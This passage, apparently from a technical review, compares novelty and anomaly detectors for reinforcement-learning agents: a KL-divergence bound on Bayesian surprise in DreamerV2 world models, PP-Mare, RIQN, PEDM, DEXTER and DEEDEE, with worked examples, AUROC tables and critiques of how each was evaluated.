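The left side is the anomaly score, which researchers call Bayesian surprise. It measures how far the current image moves the model's estimate from what the history predicted. On the right, the first term measures how much the estimate changes when both inputs are removed, and the second measures how much it changes when only the history is removed. Moving the second term to the left makes the bound easier to interpret. The error from using only the history, plus the error from using only the image, must not exceed the error from using neither.

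A novelty can break the inequality in two ways. If the image contradicts the history, the prior is wrong and the left side grows. If the image is so strange that the model cannot interpret it without the history, the image-only estimate gets worse and the right side shrinks.

In normal operation, the inequality holds only after enough training. Early in training in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds, the average surprise was larger than the right side, so the detector would have flagged everything as new. Surprise then fell, because DreamerV2's training directly reduces the divergence between posterior and prior, and the right side rose above it. As the model learned to use the history, the image-only estimate became a poorer substitute for the posterior. This lowered the right side somewhat, but it stayed above the surprise, as it also did in the Atari games.

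The bound is unproven for imperfect world models, which include any model used in practice. Zollicoffer and colleagues' formal argument assumes a perfect model with zero surprise, so the bound requires only that the right side not be negative. For imperfect models, they infer that the right side is at least as large as the surprise because it is at least zero, which does not follow. They call the bound a useful approximation without a strict guarantee, and they warn that the mathematical properties of KL divergence could cause violations when nothing is new.

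### The bound with two outcomes

Suppose that the hidden state has only two values, “door shut” and “door open”. An agent stands in front of a shut door with a key in its hand. From the history and the image together, the posterior is (0.9, 0.1), a 90 per cent probability that the door is shut. The prior is (0.8, 0.2), the no-input estimate is (0.5, 0.5) and the image-only estimate is (0.85, 0.15). The left side is then

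0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04.

On the right, KL(posterior, no-input) is about 0.37 and KL(posterior, image-only) about 0.01, so the limit is about 0.36 and there is no alarm.

Now the agent turns the key. From the history, the world model predicts that the door will open, so the prior is (0.1, 0.9). But the image still shows a shut door, so the posterior stays at (0.9, 0.1). The left side rises to about 1.76 while the right side stays at 0.36, so the detector raises an alarm. One of the MiniGrid tests contains this fault, a door that no longer opens with the right key.

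The next two cases keep the original prior, so the history is as accurate as before, and change only what the image shows when the model has no history to go with it:

| Case | Prior | Image-only estimate | Left side | Right side | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.04 | 0.36 | no |
| Door fails to open | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.85, 0.15) | 1.76 | 0.36 | yes |
| Misleading image | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.04 | −0.78 | yes |
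| Uninformative image | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.04 | 0.03 | yes |

A misleading image makes the right side of the bound negative. The surprise is a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so it always exceeds this limit and raises an alarm. An uninformative image lowers the limit almost to zero, so a surprise that was previously within the limit now exceeds it. This is useful if a broken camera caused the poor image, but a single image can also be uninformative in normal situations that depend heavily on the history. An image of a swinging pole, for example, does not show how fast the pole is moving. The detector therefore still has a threshold, which the world model recomputes at every step and which is lower when a single image shows less.

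### Nine tasks and 41 changes

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV2 agent on each of nine tasks: a MiniGrid room with a locked door, four Atari games, and four simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. They then changed the environments without retraining the agents and recorded 300 episodes for each change. Some changes were visual, such as making all the cars in the game Freeway invisible or adding noise to a robot's images. Others altered the dynamics, for example by reversing the agent's movements or increasing friction. The robots' policies and models received images instead of the joint readings that Domberg and Schildbach used for most of their robots.

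The grid-world changes came from NovGrid, a toolkit that inserts novelties into MiniGrid tasks. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts novelties by whether they affect objects or actions, and by how they affect the length of the best solution. A *barrier* makes the solution longer, as when a door now needs two keys. A *shortcut* makes it shorter, as when lava becomes harmless. A *delta* leaves its length unchanged, as when a different key opens the door. The agent's goal and its sets of possible observations and actions stay the same, so NovGrid can test whether a method detects changes within a task, but not whether it works on a different task.

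The comparison included two other detectors. RIQN, from Danesh and Fern's 2021 paper, applies a CUSUM rule to the prediction errors of an ensemble. Zollicoffer and colleagues developed the other, PP-Mare, as a simpler alternative to the bound. It decodes one image from the prior and another from the posterior, averages their absolute difference over all pixels, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a limit λ. PP-Mare resembles Domberg and Schildbach's monitor, but it predicts one step ahead instead of 16, and it compares two decoded images, while their monitor compares a forecast with the recorded observation.

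Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned the thresholds of both competing methods. The best λ was 0.5 for two of the Atari games, 1 for MiniGrid, 4 for the simulated humanoid and 7 for the Walker, a 14-fold range. In one grid world with added lava, they plotted the model's reconstruction errors, the differences between real and decoded images, and concluded that no threshold would separate normal from novel observations. A shared threshold is therefore a problem for reconstruction error, as it was for the average sensor error in Domberg and Schildbach's experiments.

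### False alarms and detections

The bound's false-positive rate was at or below one per cent in every unchanged environment, without any tuning. PP-Mare's rate was at most four per cent. RIQN's rate averaged about 28 per cent on the robots and 31 per cent on the Atari games, and it reached 52 per cent in MiniGrid. The bound also ran about 500 times faster than RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times faster on the robots, because RIQN scores every feature of the observation separately.

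These results are strong evidence that the bound avoids many of the false alarms of earlier detectors. It is harder to tell whether it avoids enough of them for continuous use, because Zollicoffer and colleagues give the false-alarm rate only as “at most one per cent”. If the rate is per step, one per cent would cause at least one false alarm in almost every run of 500 steps, whereas 0.01 per cent would do so in only about one run in 20.

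Detection depended much more on the task. The AUROC was at least 0.9 for ten of the 12 changes to Atari games, four of the five in MiniGrid and 12 of the 24 on the robots. The following selection gives the AUROC first and then the average detection delay in steps:

| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, invisible cars | ≥ 0.99; ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99; 2.3 | 0.94; 2.9 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 0.71; 53 | 0.61; 23 | 0.51; 348 |
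| Seaquest, increasing gravity | 0.95; 46 | 0.88; 24 | 0.39; 157 |
| MiniGrid, added lava | 0.73; 0.11 | 0.77; 0.17 | 0.76; ≤ 0.01 |
| Walker, slightly higher friction | 0.96; 17 | 0.94; 2.4 | 0.70; 11 |
| Walker, light image noise | 0.57; 18 | 0.41; 51 | 0.88; 2.7 |
| Quadruped, higher joint damping | 0.51; 113 | 0.42; 53 | 0.49; 103 |

The bound separated many visual changes in the Atari games almost perfectly from normal play, and it flagged invisible cars on practically the first step. With light noise on the Walker's images, however, its AUROC was only 0.57. RIQN had the higher AUROC for light noise on all four robots, but its sensitivity also caused false alarms.

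On the four-legged robot, the AUROC was about 0.51, barely above chance, for both a smaller and a larger increase in joint damping, which resists movement. The average delays were 90 and 113 steps. A detector that raised alarms at random on one per cent of steps would take about 99 steps on average, so chance could account for these detections. The poor result may be because extra damping changes the robot's position only slightly from one step to the next. The posterior corrects that small difference with each new image, and the bound does not add up the differences over time as CUSUM would. Neither rival had an AUROC above 0.5 for this change.

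The AUROC figures test only half of the method, because Zollicoffer and colleagues computed them from the surprise, the left side of the inequality. They measure how well the surprise ranks steps, not whether the right side is a good limit. The delays test the limit too, and they show a drawback of leaving it untuned. When the Walker's friction rose slightly, the surprise had a higher AUROC than PP-Mare's pixel difference, yet the bound took 17 steps to raise an alarm and PP-Mare took only two. Increasing gravity in Seaquest gave a similar result. In both cases the surprise could have supported an earlier alarm, but the limit was too high. PP-Mare had the advantage that its λ was tuned for these experiments, but an engineer with some knowledge of the likely faults would have the same advantage.

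Short detection delays can also be misleading. RIQN detected extra damping on the cart and pole after 1.7 steps on average, although its AUROC was 0.52. Its false-positive rate in that task was as high as 68 per cent, and at that rate a detector raising alarms at random would have a delay of about half a step.

Mittag and colleagues found that drift within an episode could inflate a detector's AUROC, but this is a less likely explanation for the bound's good results. Over the first 50 steps of normal runs, the surprise either started high and fell quickly or was low throughout. The high start occurs because the model has little history to predict from.

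Several of the changes made a game easier. Zollicoffer and colleagues gave the submarine in Seaquest unlimited oxygen and removed the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo, and the AUROC was at least 0.99 for both. Detecting such changes may well be useful to an operator, but it does not support assumption D, that a high score means the task is at risk. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not report how much reward the agents lost after each change, so it is unclear whether the undetected damping on the four-legged robot did any harm.

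They did compare the surprise with the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the available actions. The two were only weakly related at every stage of training. If entropy is a fair measure of the policy's confidence, this result counts against Domberg and Schildbach's assumption that the model and the policy fail together, though a policy can also be confident and wrong. The result does support using a separate detector, since the policy's entropy would not have revealed the novelties.

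### Places the agent never needed to visit

A world model learns from the agent's own experience, which becomes narrower as the policy improves. In the MiniGrid task, the agent starts on the left, unlocks a door and walks to a goal on the right. It has no reason to turn round after passing through the door, so the world model's training data rarely includes views of the door from behind.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the detector with a fake goal, disabled so that reaching it no longer ended the episode. They counted only the agent's interactions with the fake goal as truly novel. The detector also flagged ordinary views from the right side of the map, which had always been possible but which the policy had learned to avoid. Its accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for PP-Mare and 0.21 for RIQN. When they trained another agent from both sides of the map, the bound's accuracy rose to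 0.91.

The rule for raising alarms had not changed, so the low accuracy came from the training data. This weakens assumption B, that the model is accurate wherever the policy is competent. An agent might easily find its way back through a door it has never seen from behind, but the model's predictions there can still be poor. B is most likely to hold along the agent's usual routes, and becomes less likely to hold as the policy specialises, even if task performance keeps improving.

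The alarm is arguably correct, because the agent was in a situation it had not learned about. Zollicoffer and colleagues grant that such an alarm is technically correct, but say that it often responds to the wrong aspect of the situation. An operator who wants to detect changes in the world would call it a false alarm, but one who wants to know when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation would not.

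Training from both sides worked because the experimenters knew which part of the map was missing. In a larger environment, they would need to explore far more than the task requires. Jing and Boularias (2025) write in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* that most current visual world models need training data covering nearly all states and actions, or their predictions can diverge in use. They instead use a novelty detector during planning to reject actions that would take the model away from its training data. This reduces the need for wide coverage, but only by keeping the robot in familiar situations.

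Limited experience can also have the reverse effect and make a new place look ordinary. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a first-person maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room. They compared several anomaly scores on the same scripted routes through the old and new maps. One score was the divergence between posterior and prior, whose AUROC for telling the new room from familiar places was 0.24 with DreamerV3 and 0.27, 0.37 and 0.52 with three other world models. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the new room usually scored as more familiar than the rest of the maze. The AUROC for one-step image prediction error was also low, between 0.10 and 0.50.

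Wen and colleagues explain that the room had familiar walls in an unfamiliar layout, so the models made sharp predictions about it. Their method, which trains the model to estimate separately how much experience supports each prediction, reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.96. They did not test the full KL bound, and its right side might have fallen enough in the new room to raise an alarm. But Zollicoffer and colleagues' high AUROCs are based on the surprise, which here was mostly lower in the new room when it should have been higher.

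*Biased Dreams* (2026) describes a tendency that could make such errors worse. The recurrent models used in the Dreamer family can pull their imagined states towards regions well covered by the training data even when the real environment goes elsewhere, and the usual uncertainty estimates can then miss the growing error. The evidence comes from long imagined trajectories, whereas the KL bound uses a real image at every step. This should limit the drift, but the encoder must still distinguish an unusual image from normal ones.

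The fake goal and the sealed room show that unfamiliarity can either raise or lower the surprise. The back of a door raised it although nothing about the door had changed, while a newly opened room lowered it in most of the models. The first case is a problem for B. If the policy cannot cope with the new room, the second is a problem for C, the claim that the model's error rises where the policy is not competent.

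### Transformers and diffusion models

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two world models with different architectures, both on Freeway. IRIS uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a sequence of codes that represent the next image. It has no single history vector to replace with an empty one. They imitated an empty history by disabling the model's stored record of earlier steps, and a missing image by replacing it with zeros. False positives stayed at or below one per cent, but detection became less reliable:

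| Change in Freeway | DreamerV2, KL bound | IRIS, KL bound | Diamond, PP-Mare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible cars | ≥ 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recoloured cars | ≥ 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Frozen cars | 0.985 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

The values are AUROCs. With IRIS, the average delay also rose from almost zero to between 3 and 13 steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute this partly to states that IRIS had sampled too rarely in Freeway, and they describe their version of the bound for IRIS as an experiment that others could improve.

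The third model, Diamond, is a diffusion model, which generates the next image by gradually removing noise from a random one. It has no prior or posterior over a hidden state. Three of the four estimates in the bound require comparing such distributions with the posterior, so the bound cannot be computed for Diamond. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead used PP-Mare, which detected all three changes almost immediately but needs the tuned limit λ that the bound was meant to avoid. The result shows that prediction error can be useful with a diffusion model, though on only one game.

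The bound may not carry over easily even from one version of Dreamer to the next. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) gives the training objective of DreamerV3, in which the divergence between posterior and prior stops contributing once it falls below 1. Training therefore does not directly push the surprise below 1, whereas the original argument for the bound assumes that training pushes it towards zero. The right side of the bound might still be large enough in practice, but only tests on DreamerV3 could show that.

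The same follow-up uses surprise without any bound. In simulated driving and robot navigation, surprise grew as the experimenters added stronger noise to the sensors. When a vehicle has several sensors, the program searches for the combination that gives the least surprise and ignores the others. This requires no threshold because the program compares the sensors with each other. However, at least one sensor was always working in the experiments. With only one sensor, the program has no comparison to make and goes back to rejecting observations whose reconstruction error passes a threshold.

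### How general the bound is

The KL bound's false-alarm results are better evidence for level 3 than those of Domberg and Schildbach's monitor. The same rule kept the false-positive rate at or below one per cent on nine tasks, from a small grid world to a simulated humanoid. Zollicoffer and colleagues developed the rule before choosing the Atari games and robots as tests, so they could not have adjusted it to suit those tasks.

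The evidence for detection is weaker, since the same rule detected some changes immediately but did no better than chance on others. Assumption E therefore holds only in part. The bound provides a threshold without requiring knowledge of the fault, but that threshold does not suit every fault equally well. An engineer could lower it for a robot on which a missed fault would be expensive, but the test could then no longer be described as needing no tuning.

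This design cannot reach level 4 because each game or robot needs its own world model, trained until the surprise is low in normal operation. The rule cannot be applied to a task without such a model. At the start of training, the rule classified everything in MiniGrid as novel. It could do the same with a model moved to an unfamiliar game, or the model could make confident predictions about situations it was not trained on, as the models did in the opened maze room.

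The goal of detecting novelty in any domain predates this method. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched SAIL-ON, a programme to develop scientific principles for characterising novelty and to build AI systems that respond to it (DARPA, 2019). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) reports that the programme expected its description of novelty to become increasingly independent of the domain, and that it sorted novelties into eight levels, from new objects to new rules, goals and events. One test domain was the board game Monopoly. An independent evaluator introduced a hidden change during a series of 100 games and counted it as detected only if the agent had raised no earlier false alarm. The agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan,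 Soni and colleagues, 2021) detected 75 to 90 per cent of changes to attributes such as rents, but only 40 to 48 per cent of new classes of objects or actions and 32 to 52 per cent of changes such as moving properties around the board. It matched or beat the best competing team in every category by tracking Monopoly's expected rents, prices and dice probabilities, which would be of no use in another domain.

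## Dynamics ensembles against time-series statistics

The KL bound and Domberg and Schildbach's monitor both rely on a world model that the agent used during training. Many agents learn their policy directly from rewards and have no world model. For these agents, engineers can record fault-free runs of the finished policy and fit a separate detector to those runs. Two such detectors, RIQN and PEDM, predict the next state and score the prediction error. Two others, DEXTER and DEEDEE, instead check whether statistics of the last ten observations are unusual. All four need refitting for each task, so the experiments with them concern levels 2 and 3.

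### Predicting the next state

Danesh and Fern built a detector called the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) for their 2021 benchmark. It predicts each sensor reading from earlier ones, and its memory lets it use the whole run so far. It outputs samples from a probability distribution, so it can represent randomness in the environment. Five networks draw eight samples each, and the anomaly score is the average absolute distance between these 40 samples and the real observation.

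RIQN can predict several steps ahead by using its own predictions as inputs. Danesh and Fern tried horizons of one, ten and 20 steps. Longer horizons helped detect a sensor that slowly drifts, because the drift within a single step is tiny. They also delayed alarms and made it harder to detect a sensor that suddenly reads zero. With one-step predictions, the average AUROC for sensor faults was at least 0.98 on six of the seven tasks and 0.74 on the other. For changes in the physics, it was between 0.78 and 0.87. Danesh and Fern used the same CUSUM settings on all seven tasks, which makes this a small test of level 3. The result was poor, with false alarms on 7 to 17 per cent of normal steps.

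RIQN's predictions ignore the agent's actions. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, from Haider and colleagues uses them. It consists of five neural networks, each of which takes the current state and action and outputs a Gaussian distribution for every component of the next state. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows, and keeps the smallest error:

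h = min over all samples ŝ of (1/D) × Σ (ŝⱼ − sⱼ)², summed over j = 1, …, D

Here s is the observed next state and D is its number of components. One close prediction among the 1,000 is therefore enough for a transition to count as normal. With unlimited samples, some prediction would be close to any outcome, even a faulty one, but Haider and colleagues did not see this happen with 200 samples per network.

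They also tried scoring how widely the predictions were spread, much as Sedlmeier and colleagues had used disagreement within an ensemble. On severe faults, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the smallest error. They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so agreement among them does not mean that the prediction is right.

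Their main tests used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), an arm that pushes an object (Pusher) and an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher). Partway through a run, they changed the robot's mass, scaled or shifted its actions, added noise to its actions, or pushed it with a constant force. Minor faults changed the original values by about 1 per cent and severe ones by up to 100 per cent. The table gives the average AUROC for severe faults. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a transition, including its action, lies from the closest ones in the normal data.

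| Task | PEDM | RIQN | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The comparison with RIQN may be unfair, because Haider and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. On Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, PEDM's average AUROC was higher than RIQN's published figure on three tasks and lower on four. Slow drift was again the hardest case, with an AUROC of 0.57 on Cartpole and 0.63 on a walking robot.

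PEDM's high detection score on Cartpole shows how including the agent's actions helps. The policy countered even severe faults and lost only about 2 per cent of its reward, so the cart and pole stayed in familiar positions. Positions and speeds alone therefore give little evidence of a fault, but PEDM can detect that the same push now has a different effect. However, Haider and colleagues want alarms for changes that hurt the policy, and these faults hardly hurt it. Assumption D, that a high anomaly score means the task is at risk, therefore fails in one of PEDM's best results.

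Setting the alarm threshold was harder than ranking the steps. Haider and colleagues held out five of their 50 fault-free runs and used the largest error in them as the threshold. They measured the alarms by F1, which is 1 when the alarms match the anomalous steps exactly. F1 was 0.92 on Cartpole, 0.82 on Reacher and 0.75 on Pusher, but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah. Using the average error instead raised F1 to 0.83 on HalfCheetah and lowered it to 0.62 on Cartpole. HalfCheetah's runs last 1,000 steps, compared with 150 to 200 on the other tasks, so its five runs are more likely to include a rare large error that raises the threshold. The rule's strictness therefore depends on how much data it has, which counts against assumption E. PEDM ranked steps well, and Mittag and colleagues later found it the best of eight detectors on a lunar-landing task.

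### Noise that a one-step error can miss

Most of these tests add a fresh random error at every step or change the physics by a fixed amount. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that many real faults, such as a smudge on a camera lens, produce persistent errors. They argue that detectors based on one-step prediction are likely to miss these.

Let Yₜ be the error in a sensor reading at step t, and let its variance be 1. If the errors are independent, each is a new random draw. If they are correlated with the previous step, they follow

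Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where φ = 0.95 and εₜ is a little new noise. Keeping the variance of Yₜ at 1 requires εₜ to have a variance of 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. The change from one step to the next then has the variance

Var(Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁) = Var(Yₜ) + Var(Yₜ₋₁) − 2 Cov(Yₜ, Yₜ₋₁) = 2 − 2φ.

This is 2 for independent errors (φ = 0) and 0.1 for the correlated ones. The readings are as wrong as before but change more smoothly.

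Suppose the true state is constant and a dynamics model has learned from readings with independent noise. Its best prediction is always the true state, so its error is the noise itself, which has a variance of 1 both before and after the noise becomes correlated. If the model instead copied the current reading, its average squared error would fall from 2 to 0.1. The error does not rise in either case, so a detector that flags only large errors would miss the change.

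Noise can also be correlated with the step before last, so that Yₜ = φYₜ₋₂ + εₜ. Neighbouring errors are then uncorrelated, and the change from one step to the next has a variance of 2, exactly as with independent noise. A one-step comparison cannot tell the two apart, but a window of ten readings can:

| Noise with variance 1 | Variance of the change between steps | Variance of the average of ten readings | Sum of squared distances from the last reading |
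|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 0.10 | 18 |
| Correlated with the previous step | 0.1 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| Correlated with the step before last | 2 | 0.46 | 11 |

The average of ten readings varies much more when their errors are correlated, because correlated errors tend to have the same sign, while independent errors mostly cancel. The last column gives the expected sum of the squared differences between the newest reading and each of the nine before it.

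### Hundreds of statistics and an isolation forest

Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) to detect such noise. It treats each component of the observation, such as one joint angle, as a separate time series. For the last ten values of each series, a software library computes 794 statistics, including the minimum, the median, the number of peaks, measures of the frequencies present and the correlation between values one or more steps apart. An isolation forest then scores the statistics of each series, and DEXTER averages the scores across series.

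An isolation forest measures how easily a data point can be separated from the others. To build one tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of normal data, picks a statistic at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that statistic's minimum and maximum. It then repeats this within each part. Suppose one statistic has the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0. A random cut between 1.0 and 9.0 falls in the gap above 1.3 about 96 per cent of the time, which isolates the 9.0 immediately, whereas isolating the 1.1 takes several cuts. During operation, the detector passes each new window down many such trees and counts the cuts along its path. The fewer the cuts, the higher the anomaly score. The forest needs no examples of faults, and it can flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones.

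Nasvytis and colleagues chose a wide range of statistics so that the detector would not target any particular anomaly. The formula contains no task knowledge, but the statistics include correlations between time steps, which are what the new tests change.

In the simplest test, the observation consisted only of noise. In the others, a policy first trained with independent noise in its sensor readings or in the state of the simulator. At a random point in each test run, the noise became correlated without becoming larger. The experimenters also repeated Haider and colleagues' physical faults on two tasks, and they gave both detectors a CUSUM rule for raising alarms. Runs lasted about 200 steps, so a detection time near 200 means that an alarm rarely or never came. The ranges cover different noise levels or types of fault:

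| Test | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM, detection time | DEXTER, detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0.50–0.51 | 0.83–0.89 | 200 | 20–28 |
| Cartpole, noisy sensors | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 79–199 | 13–23 |
| Acrobot, noisy sensors | 0.50–0.57 | 0.71–0.99 | 80–199 | 8–43 |
| Reacher, noisy sensors, previous step | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 | 18–21 | 12–61 |
| Reacher, noisy sensors, step before last | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 | 194–201 | 72–197 |
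| Cartpole, noisy state | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 33–125 | 17–38 |
| Reacher, noisy state, previous step | 0.51–0.55 | 0.51–0.56 | 189–201 | 194–199 |
| Reacher, noisy state, step before last | 0.50–0.55 | 0.62–0.70 | 197–201 | 61–95 |
| Cartpole, severe physical faults | 0.90–1.00 | 0.55–0.71 | 1–3 | 50–200 |
| Reacher, severe physical faults | 0.56–0.99 | 0.62–0.73 | 53–201 | 52–130 |

On noise alone, PEDM did no better than chance, as the calculation predicts. DEXTER also did much better than PEDM on Cartpole and on Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum swings itself up. The sensor tests on Reacher only partly match the calculation. PEDM did no better than chance when the noise was correlated with the step before last, which leaves neighbouring readings uncorrelated, but it quickly detected noise correlated with the previous step. Its CUSUM rule adds up only errors above the normal average,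 so the one-step errors apparently rose, perhaps because the policy behaved differently once its readings stayed wrong in the same direction for many steps.

Neither detector did much better than chance when the noise affected Reacher's state and was correlated with the previous step. DEXTER averages over all components of the observation, which may hide a clear signal in a few of them, as happened with Domberg and Schildbach's average error. Nasvytis and colleagues do not report how much reward the policies lost when the noise became correlated, so the harm from missing it is unknown.

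On severe Cartpole faults the order reverses. PEDM raised an alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50 and never detected the constant force. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the longer window DEXTER needs to compute its statistics, but that window is only ten steps long. DEXTER more likely does worse because it ignores actions. The policy keeps the pole in familiar positions, so the observations alone show little of the fault.

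PEDM ranked anomalies well for four of the five severe Reacher faults, with an AUROC of at least 0.95, but for three of those four its alarm came very late or not at all. One possible cause is that a single fault-free run with unusually large errors set the CUSUM limit too high. Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that combining both kinds of detector might work best.

### When an AUROC of 0.75 means 0.25

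Nasvytis and colleagues take the unusual step of subtracting a detector's AUROC from 1 when it is below 0.5, reasoning that abnormally low scores can also reveal an anomaly. A reported 0.75 may therefore be an actual 0.25, in which case the scores usually fell after the fault and an alarm for high scores would do worse than chance.

DEXTER's AUROC for minor faults on Cartpole was between 0.72 and 0.76, higher than for most of the severe ones, although a 1 per cent change should be harder to detect than a large one. Haider and colleagues had tested an ordinary isolation forest on minor Cartpole faults, and its AUROC was 0.23. At the start of a run, the cart makes a brief movement that is rare in the training data. The forest gives this movement high anomaly scores and the rest of the run, including the fault, low ones. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.77, close to DEXTER's figures.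 DEXTER's apparent success on minor faults could therefore come from the start of the run instead of the fault.

There is some evidence against this explanation. DEXTER's CUSUM rule, which responds only to high scores, raised alarms 42 to 48 steps into these minor faults. DEXTER was also not among the eight detectors that could distinguish early steps from late ones in Mittag and colleagues' fault-free runs. But Nasvytis and colleagues do not report how often the rule raised false alarms. They aimed for false alarms in 1 per cent of fault-free runs, and their published pseudocode would probably produce more. It resets a negative sum to zero during operation but not when setting the limit. If scores differ from the average by −1, −1, +1 and +1, the sum used to set the limit never rises above 0, while the sum used in operation reaches 2. The limit would then be too low, unless the actual program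 differs from the pseudocode.

### Two statistics instead of 794

Ten readings cannot contain 794 independent pieces of information, so many of DEXTER's statistics must overlap. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep DEXTER's ten-step window and its isolation forests but replace the 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the readings. The other is the similarity between the newest reading and the earlier ones:

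k = s × exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)², summed over i = 1, …, 9

The similarity is highest when all ten readings are equal, and σ determines how quickly it falls as they spread out. The average is meant to detect shifts in the signal's overall level, and the similarity is meant to detect changes in its shape. DEEDEE needs no learned transition model, unlike methods that use one to guarantee detection.

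Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise, since neither of its statistics measures correlation directly. The earlier calculation suggests an answer for noise alone. When noise becomes correlated with the previous step, the variance of the ten-step average rises from 0.10 to 0.85, and d falls from 18 to about 3.9. Both statistics therefore move outside their usual range. Consistent with this, a version of DEEDEE that used only the average still had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.87 for noisy Cartpole sensors.

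The following averages come from the AUROC figures that Aljaafari and colleagues report for each test:

| Test | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors, Cartpole | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Noisy sensors, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Noisy state, Cartpole | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Noisy state, Reacher | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Physical faults, Pusher | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Physical faults, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.69 |

DEEDEE's claimed gain of about five percentage points over DEXTER is the average for noisy sensors, and most of it comes from Reacher. For noise in the state, the gain is about nine points, also mostly from Reacher. DEEDEE does worse than DEXTER on physical faults, though the gap may be slightly overstated, because the DEXTER figures for changes in Reacher's mass (0.85 and 0.88) are higher than those in Nasvytis and colleagues' paper (0.71 and 0.73).

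Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy sensors, but their table shows one exception, where DEEDEE scored 0.82 and PEDM scored 0.87. PEDM did much better on severe physical faults in Reacher. Its AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five faults, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE on the same faults.

The claim of about 600 times less computation is based on training times for Pusher. With 45 runs of 100 steps, DEEDEE trained in 2.17 seconds and DEXTER in 20 minutes, a ratio of about 550. PEDM took four minutes, about 110 times as long as DEEDEE. These figures do not measure how quickly each detector scores a new observation, which matters more once the robot is running. Mittag and colleagues found that DEXTER needed between 4 and 117 milliseconds to score each step, depending mainly on the number of readings, while PEDM typically needed about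 0.2. A robot that takes 20 steps per second has 50 milliseconds for each, so DEXTER could be too slow for a robot with many sensors. DEEDEE would probably avoid this problem because its two statistics take very little computation.

DEEDEE is simple, but an engineer has to choose s and σ. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned σ on 100 additional runs but do not make clear whether those runs contained faults. If those runs did contain faults, the results would not support assumption E, because the researchers would have adjusted the detector with knowledge of what could go wrong.

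### Do most faults leave the same traces?

Aljaafari and colleagues infer from DEEDEE's success that many types of anomaly change an agent's observations in similar ways, which a few simple statistics can capture. If this were true of most faults on most tasks, one small set of statistics would satisfy assumption A almost everywhere, and task-agnostic detection would not require an accurate dynamics model for every robot.

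The evidence comes from three simulated tasks. The noise tests cover only Cartpole and Reacher. They use one kind of noise and vary its strength, its timing and where it enters the loop. Since the correlation changes both of DEEDEE's statistics by simple arithmetic, success on these tests is weak evidence that DEEDEE can detect other faults. The physical tests cover Pusher and Reacher, with five types of fault each.

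The physical tests are also hard to interpret. In seven of the ten combinations of task and fault type, DEEDEE's AUROC was the same to two decimal places for minor and severe faults, and in the other three it was lower for severe faults. If the score reflected the faults, changes of up to 100 per cent should usually be easier to detect than changes of 1 per cent. The score may instead reflect how far the run has progressed, especially as Pusher, like Cartpole, starts with a brief movement that is rare in the data. Aljaafari and colleagues follow Nasvytis and colleagues' evaluation closely, and none of their AUROC figures is below 0.5, so they may have reversed low values too.

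A later comparison by Mittag and colleagues provides a better test of the general idea, although it includes neither DEEDEE nor correlated noise. One of its 15 detectors uses only the average, the spread and the step-to-step changes of each reading in a recent window. The comparison covers six tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each. It uses matched-time AUROC, so drift within a run cannot produce a good result. Four faults were suitable for all six tasks: random noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The table gives the AUROC for those four faults and for some others that were suitable for fewer tasks:

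| Fault and task | PEDM | DEXTER | Simple window statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shared faults, all six tasks | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Four shared faults, Acrobot | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Enlarged movements, Acrobot | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
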